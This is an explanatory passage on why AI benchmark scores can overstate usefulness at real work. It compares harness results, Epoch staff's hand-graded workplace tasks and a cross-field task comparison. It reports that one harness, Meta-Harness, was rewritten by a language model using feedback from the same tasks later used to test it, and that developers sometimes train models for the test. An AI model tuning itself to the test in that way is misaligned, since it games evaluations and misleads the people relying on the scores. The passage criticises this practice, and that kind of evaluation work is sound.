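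Developers can fit a harness to a benchmark too. One of the seven harnesses that Zheng and colleagues tested, Meta-Harness, began as a copy of GenericAgent. A language model then rewrote the copy using feedback from the same tasks that were later used to test it. The rewritten version scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than GenericAgent, depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues say the comparison with the other harnesses isn't fair. Even with this advantage, Meta-Harness finished sixth of seven with every model, so tuning on the test tasks didn't make up for a weaker starting point.

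### Benchmark scores and real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark results can overstate how useful AI is at work. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare students for college entrance exams.

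Three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of those two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But under hand grading, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

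Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of luck and of any one faulty grader, but it doesn't remove a weakness that most of them share. If nearly all the benchmarks in an index use tasks that are easy to grade, two models can tie on the index and still differ widely at work that takes judgment. Hong found that the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Tests with one correct answer per task would rarely reveal either fault.

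All the tasks came from one research organization, so the 17-point gap doesn't establish that Fable is better at work in general. Another November comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), put the models in a different order. It used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, written with help from specialist companies. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from a small set of its own tasks, graded by the people who normally check that work, than from either ranking.
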